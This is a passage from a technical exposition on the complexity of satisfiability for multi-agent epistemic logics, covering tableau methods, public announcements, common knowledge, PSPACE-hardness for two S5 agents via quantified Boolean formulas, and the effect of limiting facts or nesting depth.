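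This model represents the coin story with the secret peek. Bob has looked at w₀ but not at w₁, and the coin shows tails at w₂. If the procedure had set K_2 p to false at the start, w₀ itself would have been the witness that K_1 K_2 p is false, and the procedure would have produced the original two-world model of the coin.

The formula K_1 K_2 p ∧ ¬K_1 p means that Ann knows that Bob knows p, but does not know p herself. At the starting world K_1 K_2 p is true, so K_2 p and therefore p must also be true. Since K_1 p is false, the procedure builds the witness set {¬p, K_1 K_2 p, ¬K_1 p}. In the new world K_1 K_2 p again forces K_2 p and therefore p, which contradicts ¬p. The procedure has no other values to try in either world, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

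The same formula is satisfiable in the logic K_2. The witness set is {¬p, K_2 p}, which is satisfiable because Bob can "know" something false without the truth axiom. The formula is also satisfiable in KD45_2, since Ann can believe that Bob believes p without believing p herself.

### Distributed knowledge

The procedure for K_n needs only a small change to handle distributed knowledge. If D_G ψ is false, then ψ is false at some world that no member of G can rule out. The witness set therefore contains ¬ψ, everything that any member of G knows, and everything that is distributed knowledge in any subset of G. The modal depth still falls at every step, so the memory count does not change. The argument also covers T_n.

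The recursion still works for S5_n if the language has only one operator of this kind, for the group of all agents. A witness for that operator lies in the same cell as its predecessor for every agent, so it needs no further witnesses and the branch ends. Smaller overlapping groups cause trouble in S5_n, for a reason that becomes clear once the language includes common knowledge.

### Public announcements

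Public announcement logic models how agents learn by adding formulas [φ]ψ, which mean that ψ holds after somebody truthfully announces φ to all the agents together. To evaluate [φ]ψ at a world where φ is true, we delete every world where φ is false and evaluate ψ in what remains. At a world where φ is false, [φ]ψ counts as true. If somebody announces that the coin shows heads, world t disappears and Bob knows p. Announcing a true formula can make it false. For example, "The coin shows heads and Bob does not know it" is true at h but becomes false once Bob hears it.

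Jan Plaza observed in 1989 that announcements add nothing to what the language can express. Four rules are enough to remove them:

- [φ]p becomes φ → p.
- [φ]¬ψ becomes φ → ¬[φ]ψ.
- [φ](ψ ∧ χ) becomes [φ]ψ ∧ [φ]χ.
- [φ]K_i ψ becomes φ → K_i [φ]ψ.

One could therefore translate a formula and run the tableau procedure on the result, but the rules keep copying φ. *Complexity and Succinctness of Public Announcement Logic* (Lutz, 2006) gives the example [p₁][p₂]…[p_k]q, which is k announcements followed by a basic fact. The rules turn it into a formula of length exponential in k, although p₁ → (p₂ → … (p_k → q)) has the same meaning. A polynomial-memory procedure may use exponential memory on an exponentially long input, so the translation shows that the problem is decidable but gives only an exponential bound on memory.

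Lutz first replaced the four rules with a translation that keeps a list of the announcements made so far. This translation handles the example well, but its output can still be exponentially long because it repeats sub-translations. A formula of length m has at most m different sub-translations, so Lutz gives each one a new letter and writes down its definition once.

Take [K_b p]K_a q: after the announcement that Bob knows p, Ann knows q. Its translation is K_b p → K_a(K_b p → q), which contains K_b p twice. With new letters x, y and z, the definitions are

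x ↔ K_b p,  y ↔ K_a(x → q),  z ↔ (x → y),

and the task is now to decide whether z can be true at a world when the definitions hold there and at every other world that matters. The new formula is not equivalent to the old one, since it mentions letters that the old one lacks. But it is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, which is all a satisfiability test requires.

With a single S5 agent, putting one K in front of the definitions makes them hold in all relevant worlds. With several agents, Lutz uses an operator for "everyone knows", nested as deeply as necessary. Writing that nesting with the K_i alone would again take exponential length, because each "everyone knows" expands into one formula per agent. But satisfiability stays in PSPACE when "everyone knows" is added to the language as a separate operator. Lutz therefore concludes that satisfiability with announcements is NP-complete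 for one S5 agent and PSPACE-complete for several, the same as without announcements.

Lutz proves that announcements can make formulas exponentially shorter over models with unrestricted relations and two agents. Lutz left the S5 case open, and Kooi and co-authors later proved the same for S5 with more than three agents. A translation that removes announcements and preserves meaning therefore cannot always be short, so Lutz's translation needs its new letters to stay short.

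A tableau procedure can also handle the announcements directly, without translating anything first. The one in *A tableau method for public announcement logics*, by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, runs in polynomial memory.

### Common knowledge and long chains

The memory bound for every procedure so far relies on the formula's modal depth to limit the search. Whether a formula of modal depth d is true at a world depends only on worlds at most d steps away. Common knowledge removes this limit, because C_G φ requires φ to hold at every world reachable in any number of steps.

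Halpern and Moses show that a short formula with common knowledge can force a model to contain an exponentially long chain of worlds. A binary counter is one way to do it. Let n basic facts c₁, …, c_n stand for the digits of a binary number, with c₁ as the last digit. The formula says that all digits are 0 at the starting world, and that the following is common knowledge between Ann and Bob:

- If the number here is even, Ann considers some odd-numbered world possible, and every such world has the next number.
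- If the number here is odd and not all digits are 1, Bob considers some even-numbered world possible, and every such world has the next number.

For n = 3 this forces the chain

000 –Ann– 001 –Bob– 010 –Ann– 011 –Bob– 100 –Ann– 101 –Bob– 110 –Ann– 111,

where each link joins two worlds that the named agent cannot tell apart. "The next number" is easy to express: a digit changes exactly when all the digits after it are 1. So the formula has length of the order of n², and inside the common knowledge operator it has modal depth one. Yet each of the 2^n numbers must occur at some world. Twenty digits already require more than a million worlds in a row, and a recursion that keeps one record for each world on the current branch runs out of polynomial memory.

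However, a long chain alone does not put the problem beyond PSPACE, because a program can check this chain while storing only the current world and the next one. Each agent in the chain confuses at most two worlds, and Spaan's result mentioned earlier shows that satisfiability with common knowledge is PSPACE-complete for two agents with this restriction. The problem becomes harder when the model must be both exponentially deep and branching, because a program must then store the branching points it has yet to return to.

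Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, show how a formula can use both to describe the runs of an alternating Turing machine, an idealised computer with two kinds of state. In an existential state, the machine accepts if at least one possible next move leads to acceptance. In a universal state, it accepts only if every possible next move does. A run is like the game for quantified Boolean formulas, except that it can last for exponentially many moves instead of ending after one move per variable, even though each position fits into polynomial memory.

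In Fischer and Ladner's formula, every world stands for one configuration of the machine. The basic facts at a world give the symbol in each memory cell, the position of the reading head and the machine's state. One part of the formula describes the starting configuration. Another part, which must hold at every reachable world, requires that each cell has exactly one symbol, cells away from the head stay unchanged, an existential state has at least one correct successor, and a universal state has all of them. The machine carries a counter so that it never repeats a configuration and cannot appear to accept by looping. The number of symbols in the formula grows only in proportion to the memory the machine uses.

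The proof uses only a single basic program and the phrase "after any number of repetitions". If we read the program as Ann's accessibility relation, that phrase expresses common knowledge in a group whose only member is Ann. The formula therefore carries over unchanged to K_1 with common knowledge.

Alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, so satisfiability is EXPTIME-hard. The proof also gives an explicit lower bound on running time. Some problems can be solved in 3^n steps but not in 2^n, because a program with the extra time can simulate every faster program and give the opposite answer. Fischer and Ladner encode such a problem and conclude that, for some constant c greater than 1, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length n within c^(n/log n) steps. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, and the proof does not assume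 that P differs from PSPACE.

### Working with all the worlds at once

An algorithm for the language with common knowledge can use exponential memory. It lists every assignment of true and false to the subformulas that obeys the propositional rules, at most 2^m of them, and treats each as a possible world. It then removes any world with a false K_i ψ for which no remaining world can serve as a witness, and any world with a false C_G ψ from which no chain of remaining worlds leads to one where ψ is false. It repeats this until no more worlds can be removed. The formula is satisfiable if a world that makes it true remains.

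Each round removes at least one world, so there are at most 2^m rounds, and the whole search takes exponential time. *Computability and Complexity*, a chapter in the textbook by Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema, calls the technique elimination of Hintikka sets and uses it for propositional dynamic logic. For their upper bound on common knowledge, Halpern and Moses cite Emerson and Halpern (1985), who gave an exponential-time algorithm for CTL, a branching-time logic.

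The test for C_G ψ has no counterpart in S4_n, where linking back to an earlier world was always safe. With common knowledge, a search that has to reach a world where ψ is false could go round a loop forever without reaching one.

Elimination also works for K_n without common knowledge. Its time bound, 2^(cm) for some constant c, is better than the recursive procedure's, but it may have to store all 2^m worlds.

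### Overlapping groups and private news

Distributed knowledge can bring back the effect of common knowledge in S5. In a model with three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol, the worlds that Ann cannot rule out from the starting world form a cell, and within it K_a φ means that φ is true throughout the cell. The worlds in the cell that neither Ann nor Bob can rule out are those that Bob cannot rule out, so their distributed knowledge behaves like the knowledge of an ordinary S5 agent. The same is true of Ann and Carol. Conversely, any model for two S5 agents becomes such a cell if we add Ann as a third agent who can rule nothing out.

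Satisfiability for two S5 agents with an added operator for "true everywhere in the model" reduces to satisfiability for three S5 agents with distributed knowledge. Spaan shows that, except in very trivial cases, adding that operator makes a logic EXPTIME-hard. The usual statement that distributed knowledge leaves the complexity unchanged is therefore wrong for three S5 agents with overlapping groups, unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal. It is right for K_n and T_n with any groups, and for S5_n when the only group is that of all the agents.

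Public announcements still do not raise the complexity when the language includes common knowledge. Lutz proves that the combination is EXPTIME-complete, the same as common knowledge alone, by translating it into propositional dynamic logic. The translation needs this richer language because some formulas with both operators, such as [p]¬C_G ¬q, have no equivalent that uses common knowledge without announcements.

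Polynomial memory is enough for public announcements because every agent hears the same thing. Charrier and Schwarzentruber consider event models, which can also describe private announcements, where some agents learn a fact and others do not notice. With both event models and common knowledge, satisfiability is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(2^k), where k is polynomial in the length of the input.

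## Why does a second agent make the problem harder?

The tableau procedure needs only polynomial memory for any number of S5 agents, but with one agent, satisfiability is in NP and, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, exactly as hard as it is for propositional logic. An introspective agent's knowledge about its own knowledge adds nothing new, but its knowledge about another agent's knowledge can.

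### Nesting with one agent

Suppose that Ann is the only agent. From any world in one of her S5 cells, exactly the worlds of that cell are accessible. K_a φ therefore has the same truth value at every world in the cell, which gives two equivalences:

K_a K_a φ ↔ K_a φ  and  K_a ¬K_a φ ↔ ¬K_a φ.

Putting K_a in front of a formula that already begins with K_a or ¬K_a doesn't change when it is true, so we can delete the outer K_a. When the inner operator is only part of the formula, we can often move it out. For example, K_a(p ∨ K_a q) is equivalent to K_a p ∨ K_a q. If Ann knows q, both sides are true. If she does not, K_a q is false throughout her cell and both sides reduce to K_a p. Repeating such steps turns every formula about a single S5 agent into an equivalent formula of modal depth at most one.

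The rewriting can make a formula much longer, so Fagin and colleagues' chapter *Completeness and Complexity* uses models instead to prove that the problem is in NP. Suppose that φ is true at a world s. We can ignore everything outside Ann's cell around s. For every subformula K_a ψ of φ that is false at s, we pick one world in the cell where ψ is false. We then keep s and the picked worlds and discard the rest.

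Every part of φ has the same truth value as before at the worlds that remain. Only the case K_a ψ needs an argument. If K_a ψ was true, ψ was true throughout the cell and is still true at every remaining world. If K_a ψ was false at some remaining world t, it was also false at s, because it has a single truth value in the cell. So we kept a world where ψ is false, which Ann cannot rule out at t.

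A formula with k knowledge operators therefore needs at most k + 1 worlds, even if the original model was infinite. The small model can serve as a certificate. For a formula of length m, it lists the truth values of at most m basic facts at no more than m worlds, which takes at most about m² bits, and checking it takes about m³ steps.

*Computability and Complexity* presents this as a general method with two requirements. Every satisfiable formula must have a model of polynomial size, and a program must be able to check in polynomial time whether a given finite model is a model of the logic. For S5, the program only has to check that the relation is an equivalence relation. In general, though, the second requirement is important, because Spaan proves that a logic with one operator can have small models for all its satisfiable formulas and still be undecidable. Spaan constructs uncountably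 many logics with small models, but there are only countably many programs, so some of these logics have no program that decides them.

The argument for KD45_1 is nearly the same. The starting world s may lie outside the set S of worlds that the agent considers possible there, but the worlds accessible from s and from each world in S are exactly those in S. So K_a ψ again has the same truth value at s and throughout S. We keep s and one witness from S for each false K_a ψ, or a single world from S if no K_a ψ is false.

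Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, show that negative introspection is enough for small models, even without truth, consistency or positive introspection. The relation then only has to be Euclidean. Let S be the set of worlds accessible from the starting world s₀. By the Euclidean condition, the worlds in S are all accessible from one another, and the same worlds are accessible from each of them. Without positive introspection, these may include a further set S′ of worlds not accessible from s₀. The worlds accessible from any world in S or S′ are exactly those in S and S′, so no further worlds can be reached.

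K ψ can therefore change its truth value at most once, between s₀ and the rest of the model. If K ψ is false at s₀, it is also false at the later worlds, because everything accessible from s₀ is accessible from them too, so one witness in S is enough for every world. If K ψ is true at s₀ but false afterwards, one witness in S′ is enough. Each K ψ thus needs at most one witness, and a satisfiable formula of length m has a model with at most m worlds.

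The published proof has a small gap. Halpern and Rêgo pick a witness in S′ only when K K ψ itself occurs in the formula, which can be too few. The formula

K p ∧ K(q ∨ ¬K p) ∧ ¬K q

is satisfiable in a Euclidean model and does not contain K K p, but it needs a world in S′ where p is false. To repair the proof, pick a witness whenever K ψ is true at s₀ and false at the worlds in S. If no K ψ is false at s₀, that world is enough on its own. The bound on the number of worlds stays the same.

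### A game as a tree of worlds

The hardness proof starts from the game for quantified Boolean formulas. Given a formula Q₁p₁ … Q_n p_n β, where each Q_i is ∀ or ∃ and β is propositional, we want an epistemic formula that is satisfiable exactly when the ∃-player can win. The easiest logic to begin with is K_1, whose accessibility relation can be anything. Since it has only one agent, we write K and M without an agent subscript.

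A world at level i represents the position after i moves. The facts p₁, …, p_n record the values chosen, and extra facts ℓ₀, …, ℓ_n mark the levels. The starting world must satisfy ℓ₀, and every world up to n steps away must satisfy these requirements:

- If Q_i is ∀, then ℓ_(i−1) → M(ℓ_i ∧ p_i) ∧ M(ℓ_i ∧ ¬p_i). The ∀-player may choose either value, so the model needs a successor for each.
- If Q_i is ∃, then ℓ_(i−1) → M ℓ_i. One successor is enough, and the value of p_i there is the ∃-player's choice.
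- For every earlier variable p_j, with j < i, ℓ_(i−1) → (p_j → K(ℓ_i → p_j)) ∧ (¬p_j → K(ℓ_i → ¬p_j)). These formulas carry earlier choices down to the next level.
- At the last level, ℓ_n → β.

Let θ be the conjunction of all these requirements. The translation is

ℓ₀ ∧ θ ∧ Kθ ∧ KKθ ∧ … ∧ K^n θ,

where K^n stands for n operators in a row. There are about n²/2 pairs of levels and earlier variables and n + 1 copies of θ, so the length is of the order of n³, plus n + 1 copies of β.

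Suppose the quantified formula is true. Then the ∃-player has a winning strategy, and we can build a tree with one world for every position that can arise when the ∃-player follows that strategy. Each world has the marker for its level and the values chosen so far. The tree meets all the requirements, including β at the leaves, because the strategy is winning.

Conversely, suppose that the translation is true at some world of some model. The ∃-player can then choose values by moving through the model's worlds, starting from that one. When the ∀-player chooses a value for p_i, the ∃-player moves to an accessible world at the next level where p_i has that value, which exists by the first requirement. On their own turn, the ∃-player moves to any accessible world at the next level and chooses the value that p_i has there. Variables chosen earlier keep their values after each move. After n moves,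 the ∃-player has reached a world where β is true and every variable has its chosen value, so the ∃-player wins.

In K_1 we could do without the markers, because the number of K's in front of a requirement fixes the level at which it applies. We could put the first move's requirement at the root, the second move's after one K, and so on. But Ladner's reduction also has to work for S4_1, where an agent's step can stay in place or skip a level. The markers in the carrying formulas pick out the worlds exactly one level down, and Ladner's formula gives the right answer for every logic between K_1 and S4_1.

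For a single S5 agent, the translation fails even with the markers. The formula ∀p ∃q (p ↔ q) is true, and its translation requires two worlds at level one, one with p and one with ¬p. In S5_1, all the worlds lie in the same cell, so every level-two world is accessible from both. The carrying formula at the p world then makes p true at every level-two world, and the carrying formula at the ¬p world makes p false there. Since the translation also requires a level-two world, it is unsatisfiable even though the quantified formula is true. This does not happen in S4_1, because accessibility does not lead back up the tree and down another branch.

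### One step becomes two

A second agent lets us keep the branches separate. We replace every K in θ by K_a K_b and every M by M_a M_b, so that one move in the game becomes a step for Ann followed by a step for Bob. With one S5 agent, two steps lead no further than one, but when Ann's and Bob's steps alternate, each step can lead to worlds that the earlier steps could not reach. K_a K_b K_a K_b p is therefore in general stronger than K_a K_b p.

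For ∀p ∃q (p ↔ q), the requirements become:

- ℓ₀ → M_a M_b(ℓ₁ ∧ p) ∧ M_a M_b(ℓ₁ ∧ ¬p)
- ℓ₁ → M_a M_b ℓ₂
- ℓ₁ → (p → K_a K_b(ℓ₂ → p)) ∧ (¬p → K_a K_b(ℓ₂ → ¬p))
- ℓ₂ → (p ↔ q)

If θ is their conjunction, the whole translation in S5_2 is

ℓ₀ ∧ K_a K_b K_a K_b θ.

We no longer need separate copies of θ for shorter distances, because the truth axiom lets us drop operators from the front.

The following model satisfies it at r:

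y –Bob– x –Ann– v –Bob– u –Ann– r –Ann– u′ –Bob– v′ –Ann– x′ –Bob– y′

Each link joins two worlds that the named agent cannot tell apart. Ann also cannot tell u from u′, since both are in her cell with r. The world r is the start of the game, v and v′ are the positions after the ∀-player's choice, and y and y′ are the positions at the end. The other four worlds only connect these positions and have no marker.

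| World | Marker | p | q | Ann's cell | Bob's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | ℓ₀ | either | either | r, u, u′ | r |
| u | none | either | either | r, u, u′ | u, v |
| v | ℓ₁ | true | either | v, x | u, v |
| x | none | either | either | v, x | x, y |
| y | ℓ₂ | true | true | y | x, y |
| u′ | none | either | either | r, u, u′ | u′, v′ |
| v′ | ℓ₁ | false | either | v′, x′ | u′, v′ |
| x′ | none | either | either | v′, x′ | x′, y′ |
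| y′ | ℓ₂ | false | false | y′ | x′, y′ |

From r, a step by Ann to u and then one by Bob to v lead to a level-one world where p is true. On the other side, the same steps through u′ lead to v′, where p is false. From v, a step by Ann and then one by Bob can end at u, v, x or y. Only y has the marker ℓ₂, and p is true there, so the carrying formula holds at v. By the same reasoning, it holds at v′. At each end of the line, p and q have the same value.

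The example also shows why the carrying formulas need markers in S5_2. Suppose they had no markers and only required p to keep its value from one pair of steps to the next. Ann and Bob can both stand still, so the requirement would already apply at r. Then p would need the same value at v and v′ as at r, although its values at v and v′ must differ. Going back causes a similar problem. From u, Ann can step across to u′, and Bob can then step to v′. If the value of p at v also had to be carried onward from u, it would end up on the wrong branch. With markers, the requirements are vacuous at r and u, and they constrain only the worlds one level below v and v′.

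Now swap the quantifiers. The translation of the false formula ∃q ∀p (p ↔ q) has these requirements:

- ℓ₀ → M_a M_b ℓ₁
- ℓ₁ → M_a M_b(ℓ₂ ∧ p) ∧ M_a M_b(ℓ₂ ∧ ¬p)
- ℓ₁ → (q → K_a K_b(ℓ₂ → q)) ∧ (¬q → K_a K_b(ℓ₂ → ¬q))
- ℓ₂ → (p ↔ q)

Any model must contain a level-one world, which must have a level-two successor with p and another with ¬p. If q is true at the level-one world, the carrying formula makes it true at the successor with ¬p. But then p ↔ q is false at that successor, contrary to the last requirement. If q is false at the level-one world, the successor with p causes the same contradiction. So no model exists. Without the carrying formula, the translation would be satisfiable, because the two level-two worlds could have different values of q.

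The general proof works the same way. If the quantified formula is true, we take the ∃-player's strategy tree and add an unmarked world between every position and its parent. Ann cannot tell a position from the unmarked worlds just below it, and Bob cannot tell an unmarked world from the position just below it. Quantified Boolean formulas reduce to S5_2 in polynomial time, so S5_2 is PSPACE-hard. The tableau procedure puts it in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete.

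The same construction works for KD45_2 once the formula again includes every copy of θ, one for each distance from 0 to n pairs of steps. The tree model is an S5_2 model, so it is also a KD45_2 model and a K_2 model. Conversely, the argument that turns a model into a winning strategy uses only the truth clauses, so it works in any model. The formula is therefore satisfiable in S5_2 exactly when it is satisfiable in K_2, and the proof covers every logic whose satisfiable formulas include all those of S5_2 and are all satisfiable in K_2. Spaan states the hardness criterion in this general form. The translation uses a separate fact for every variable and level, but the problem remains PSPACE-complete when formulas may mention only one fact.

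### Why no small model will do

The translation can also force very large models. Take a quantified formula with n universal quantifiers and no existential ones that is trivially true, such as

∀p₁ … ∀p_n (p₁ ∨ ¬p₁).

Every model of the S5_2 translation must contain a separate level-n world for each combination of values of p₁, …, p_n, so it has at least 2^n worlds. With 30 variables, the translation has fewer than 15,000 symbols but needs more than a billion worlds. A one-agent S5 formula of the same length never needs more than 15,000.

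The small-model proof fails once Bob is in the model. It used the fact that if K_a ψ is false at any of the remaining worlds, it is also false at the starting world s, so the witness picked for s works at all of them. But now a remaining world t can lie in a different cell of Ann's partition, and K_a ψ may be true at s and false at t. Then t needs its own witness, which may in turn require new worlds for Bob, where Ann's knowledge is different again.

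The need for large models does not prove that a problem is hard, because it might have short certificates of another kind. The reduction rules this out unless NP equals PSPACE, because if satisfiability for two S5 agents had short certificates of any kind, so would the truth of quantified Boolean formulas.

### Which agents are hard to combine?

The construction uses surprisingly little of S5. Spaan isolated what it needs and obtained a criterion for joining any two one-agent logics. The agents' axioms must allow us to place models side by side without connecting them, as those of all five standard logics do. The combined problem is then PSPACE-hard if the two agents' relations can form a small pattern with a start world and two end worlds such that:

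- one fixed sequence of steps, for instance Ann and then Bob, leads from the start world to both end worlds;
- for each agent, either all three worlds are accessible from themselves or none of them is;
- one agent has no links between the start world and any other world, and the other agent has no links between either end world and any other world.

In the model above, the worlds r, u, u′, v and v′ form such a pattern, with r as the start world and v and v′ as the end worlds. A step for Ann followed by a step for Bob leads from r to each end world. Every world is accessible from itself. Bob has no links between r and any other world, and within the pattern Ann has no links between v or v′ and any other world.

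To build a tree, we attach a new copy of the pattern at each end world, which becomes the start world of the new copy. The condition on self-access is necessary because these two worlds become one. The condition on links ensures that each agent's relation still satisfies the agent's axioms. If Ann had links on both sides of the point where two copies meet, her links could join into longer chains than her axioms permit, or into a single large cell, as happened with one S5 agent.

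One fixed sequence of steps must lead to both branches so that the formula can stay short. If each agent had at most one world accessible from any given world, Ann's step could lead to the left branch and Bob's to the right, and the two agents together could form complete binary trees of any depth. But each leaf would then have its own sequence of steps, and a short formula contains only a few sequences. When the same sequence leads to both branches, n repetitions of K_a K_b cover all 2^n leaves.

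In Spaan's simplest example, which doesn't involve introspection, each of Ann's structures is one world with two successors, and each of Bob's is one world with one successor. None of these successors has successors of its own. Satisfiability for either agent alone is clearly in NP, because it only requires deciding whether a formula can hold somewhere in one fixed, tiny structure. Satisfiability for both together is PSPACE-complete, because Ann's relation branches and a step along Bob's leads to a new world where Ann's can branch again.

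Spaan also proves that if neither agent is trivial and no such pattern exists, the combined problem is in NP, because only polynomially many worlds can affect any formula's truth value. The proof covers every way the two agents' relations can avoid the pattern. A similar classification holds for combinations of any number of one-agent logics. The combined problem stays within PSPACE provided that each agent's own decision procedure still works when we restrict which sets of formulas may be true together at a world. Spaan checks this condition for S5_1, K_1, T_1 and S4_1.

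### Two explanations for the gap

S5_1 is in NP, while K_1, T_1 and S4_1, which also have only one agent, are PSPACE-complete. Halpern and Rêgo attribute the difference to negative introspection. They consider the logics formed by adding any selection of truth, consistency, positive introspection and negative introspection to the distribution axiom, and prove that satisfiability is NP-complete if the selection includes negative introspection and PSPACE-complete otherwise. They remark that this follows easily from well-known techniques but that nobody seems to have noticed it before. The result covers only logics built from these axioms, so it does not apply to S4.3, which lacks negative introspection but is in NP.

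Vardi attributed the complexity to the ability to combine separate items of knowledge, which corresponds to the axiom K p ∧ K q → K(p ∧ q). People do not always combine what they accept. For example, someone may accept, for each ticket in a large lottery, that it will lose, without accepting that all the tickets will lose.

We can connect the two explanations by counting the witnesses that a model needs. In K_1, whether a world can be a witness for a false K ψ depends on ψ and on the whole list of things the agent knows. A formula of length m allows at most m choices of ψ but up to 2^m lists, and the list can change from one world to the next. In the translation of a quantified formula, the list at each world records all the moves made so far.

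Now suppose that the agent cannot combine items of knowledge but still knows whatever follows from any single item. If K χ is true and K ψ is false, there must be a world where χ is true and ψ is false. The agent's other knowledge does not matter, so the same world can be used wherever that pair of formulas occurs in the model. There are at most m² pairs, so a model with roughly m² worlds is enough.

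Negative introspection also keeps the number of witnesses small, but it does so by limiting how often the agent's list of knowledge can change. The agent can still combine everything it knows, so a witness still depends on the whole list. The list is the same throughout an S5 cell, and in Halpern and Rêgo's Euclidean models it can change only once, after the first step. About m witnesses are enough because there are so few lists, rather than exponentially many. Among these one-agent logics, the problem is therefore hard only when the agent can combine its knowledge and its list can keep changing.

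With two agents, negative introspection no longer keeps the lists fixed. Ann's list stays the same only within one of her own cells, and a step by Bob can lead out of that cell. In the nine-world model, Ann knows K_b(ℓ₂ → p) at v, but at v′ she knows K_b(ℓ₂ → ¬p). A path from v to v′ takes Bob's step to u, then Ann's to u′, then Bob's to v′. Both agents have full introspection at both worlds, but the axiom ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ does not constrain what Bob knows about Ann.

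We could try to extend the axiom from one agent to the other by requiring

¬K_a φ → K_b ¬K_a φ,

so that whenever Ann does not know something, Bob knows that she does not. This is a very strong assumption. In S5 models, it requires that if Bob cannot tell w from v, then any world Ann cannot rule out at w is also one she cannot rule out at v. Because Ann cannot rule out w at w, she cannot rule out w at v either. Hence any two worlds that Bob confuses are worlds that Ann confuses too, and Bob knows everything that Ann knows.

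Under that assumption, the problem is back in NP. Each of Ann's cells is a union of Bob's cells, so every world reachable from the start lies in one cell of Ann's. We pick the start and one witness for each false K_a ψ. Then, for each world picked, we add a witness in the same cell of Bob's for every K_b ψ that is false there. This gives at most (m + 1)² worlds. The hardness proof for S5_2 therefore needs models in which neither agent is better informed throughout. In the nine-world model, for example, Bob knows more than Ann at r, and Ann knows more than Bob at y.

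## Does limiting the number of agents, facts or levels of nesting help?

The S5_2 translation of a quantified Boolean formula with n variables uses two agents and 2n + 1 facts, and nests knowledge operators 2n + 2 deep. Everyday reasoning about other people rarely needs so many facts at such depth, so fixing one of these numbers in advance might make satisfiability easier to decide.

Halpern and Moses's theorem implies that limiting the number of agents helps only in S5 and KD45, and only when the limit is one. A limit of two agents helps no more than a limit of a hundred, and with a single agent the language can no longer express what one agent knows about another.

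In 1995 Halpern worked out the effect of limiting the facts, the modal depth, or both:

| What we limit | K_n, T_n | S4_n | S5_1, KD45_1 | S5_n, KD45_n with n ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Facts, to one | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | linear time | PSPACE-complete |
| Depth, to a fixed number from two up | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
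| Both | linear time | linear time | linear time | linear time |

### One fact

With one S5 agent, two worlds in the same cell satisfy the same formulas if the same facts hold in both. If p is the only fact, there are four possible situations, because the cell contains p-worlds, ¬p-worlds or both, and the actual world is in the cell. A program can evaluate any formula in all four, however deep its nesting, in time proportional to its length. For KD45_1 there are six situations, because the actual world may lie outside the set the agent considers possible.

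For k facts in S5_1, the number of situations is 2^k · 2^(2^k − 1), which is 32 for two facts and about 69 billion for five. This number does not depend on the formula, so the time is still linear for any fixed k. *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) explains this by "local tabularity", the property that a fixed finite list of facts yields only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning. S4.3, the other logic in NP mentioned earlier, does not have this property. Rybakov and Chagrov, in *Константные формулы в модальных логиках* ("Constant formulas in modal logics"), prove that S4.3 takes polynomial time with one fact but is NP-complete again with two.

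With two S5 agents, nested formulas can replace the missing facts. One way to do this starts from the tree model in the hardness proof. We keep a single fact p, make it false throughout the tree, and attach chains of new worlds to the positions of the game. A chain attached to position v has the form

v –Ann– x₁ –Bob– x₂ –Ann– x₃ …

where p is true at x₁, false at x₂, true at x₃ and so on. These formulas test for chains with one, two and three links:

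- C₁ = M_a(p ∧ K_b p)
- C₂ = M_a(p ∧ M_b(¬p ∧ K_a ¬p))
- C₃ = M_a(p ∧ M_b(¬p ∧ M_a(p ∧ K_b p)))

Each step in C_j switches agents and flips the value of p. A step cannot stay at the same world, because p would keep its value, or go back along the link just followed, because that link belongs to the other agent. The K at the end requires the chain to stop there. So C_j is true at v exactly when a chain with j links starts at v.

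We give every position a chain with one link and a chain with two, which together mark it as a position. Chains with 3, 4, …, 2n + 3 links stand for the 2n + 1 original facts. In the translation, we replace each p_i by the C_j for its chain, and each level marker by C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C_j. Further along a chain there is only one way onward, so C₁ and C₂ are never both true there. The other worlds in Ann's cell around a position satisfy the same C_j as the position, which is harmless because every requirement in the translation now depends only on which of Ann's cells a world is in.

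If the quantified formula is true, the tree with its chains satisfies the new formula. Conversely, any model of the new formula becomes a model of the old one if we make each old fact true exactly where its replacement is true. The new formula is only polynomially longer, so S5_2 is PSPACE-hard with one fact. As before, the argument also covers KD45_2 and the other logics between K_2 and S5_2.

S4_1 has only one agent, so formulas can't alternate between agents, but they can still express how often p changes value along a path. Rybakov and Chagrov corrected an inaccuracy in Halpern's proof for S4 while keeping his idea, and their proof confirms that one fact is enough for PSPACE-hardness.

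S5_1 is easy with one fact because its models must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and symmetry alone would not be enough. *Complexity of finite-variable fragments of propositional modal logics of symmetric frames* (2019) proves that one fact is enough for PSPACE-hardness in every logic between K and KTB, the logic of reflexive and symmetric models. S4.2 is stronger than S4 and weaker than S5. In its models, any two worlds accessible from a third both have access to some common world. Two facts are enough to make S4.2 PSPACE-complete, but *Logics with the axiom of convergence* (2025) lists the one-fact case as open.

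### No facts at all

A formula needs no facts if the language has the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false). In most of the standard logics, such formulas are trivial. If an agent always considers some world possible, K_i ⊤ is equivalent to ⊤ and K_i ⊥ to ⊥, so we can reduce any formula without facts to ⊤ or ⊥ by working from the inside out. Rybakov and Chagrov note that this takes at most quadratic time in S4 and in every other logic that includes the consistency axiom, which covers every logic in the five-logic table except K_n.

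In K_n, an agent may consider no world possible. At such a dead end for Ann, K_a ⊥ is true, so she "knows" even a contradiction. Dead ends let us count steps without using p. For example, M_a M_a ⊤ ∧ K_a K_a K_a ⊥ is true exactly where Ann's longest path has two steps. Path lengths can then stand for facts, as the chains did in S5_2.

Rybakov and Chagrov prove that satisfiability without facts is PSPACE-hard for every logic between K_1 and K4 (K_1 with positive introspection). So the problem can be PSPACE-hard even with one agent and no facts, but only if the agent's beliefs may be inconsistent.

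*Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* shows that, in logics like those of Vardi's agents who cannot combine separate items of knowledge, satisfiability remains NP-complete even for formulas that contain no facts.

### Shallow nesting

Bounding the modal depth helps because it limits the size of the search tree. In the tableau procedure for K_n, T_n or S5_n, a formula of length m and depth d produces branches of at most d + 1 worlds, and each world needs at most m witnesses. The whole tree therefore has at most

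1 + m + m² + … + m^d

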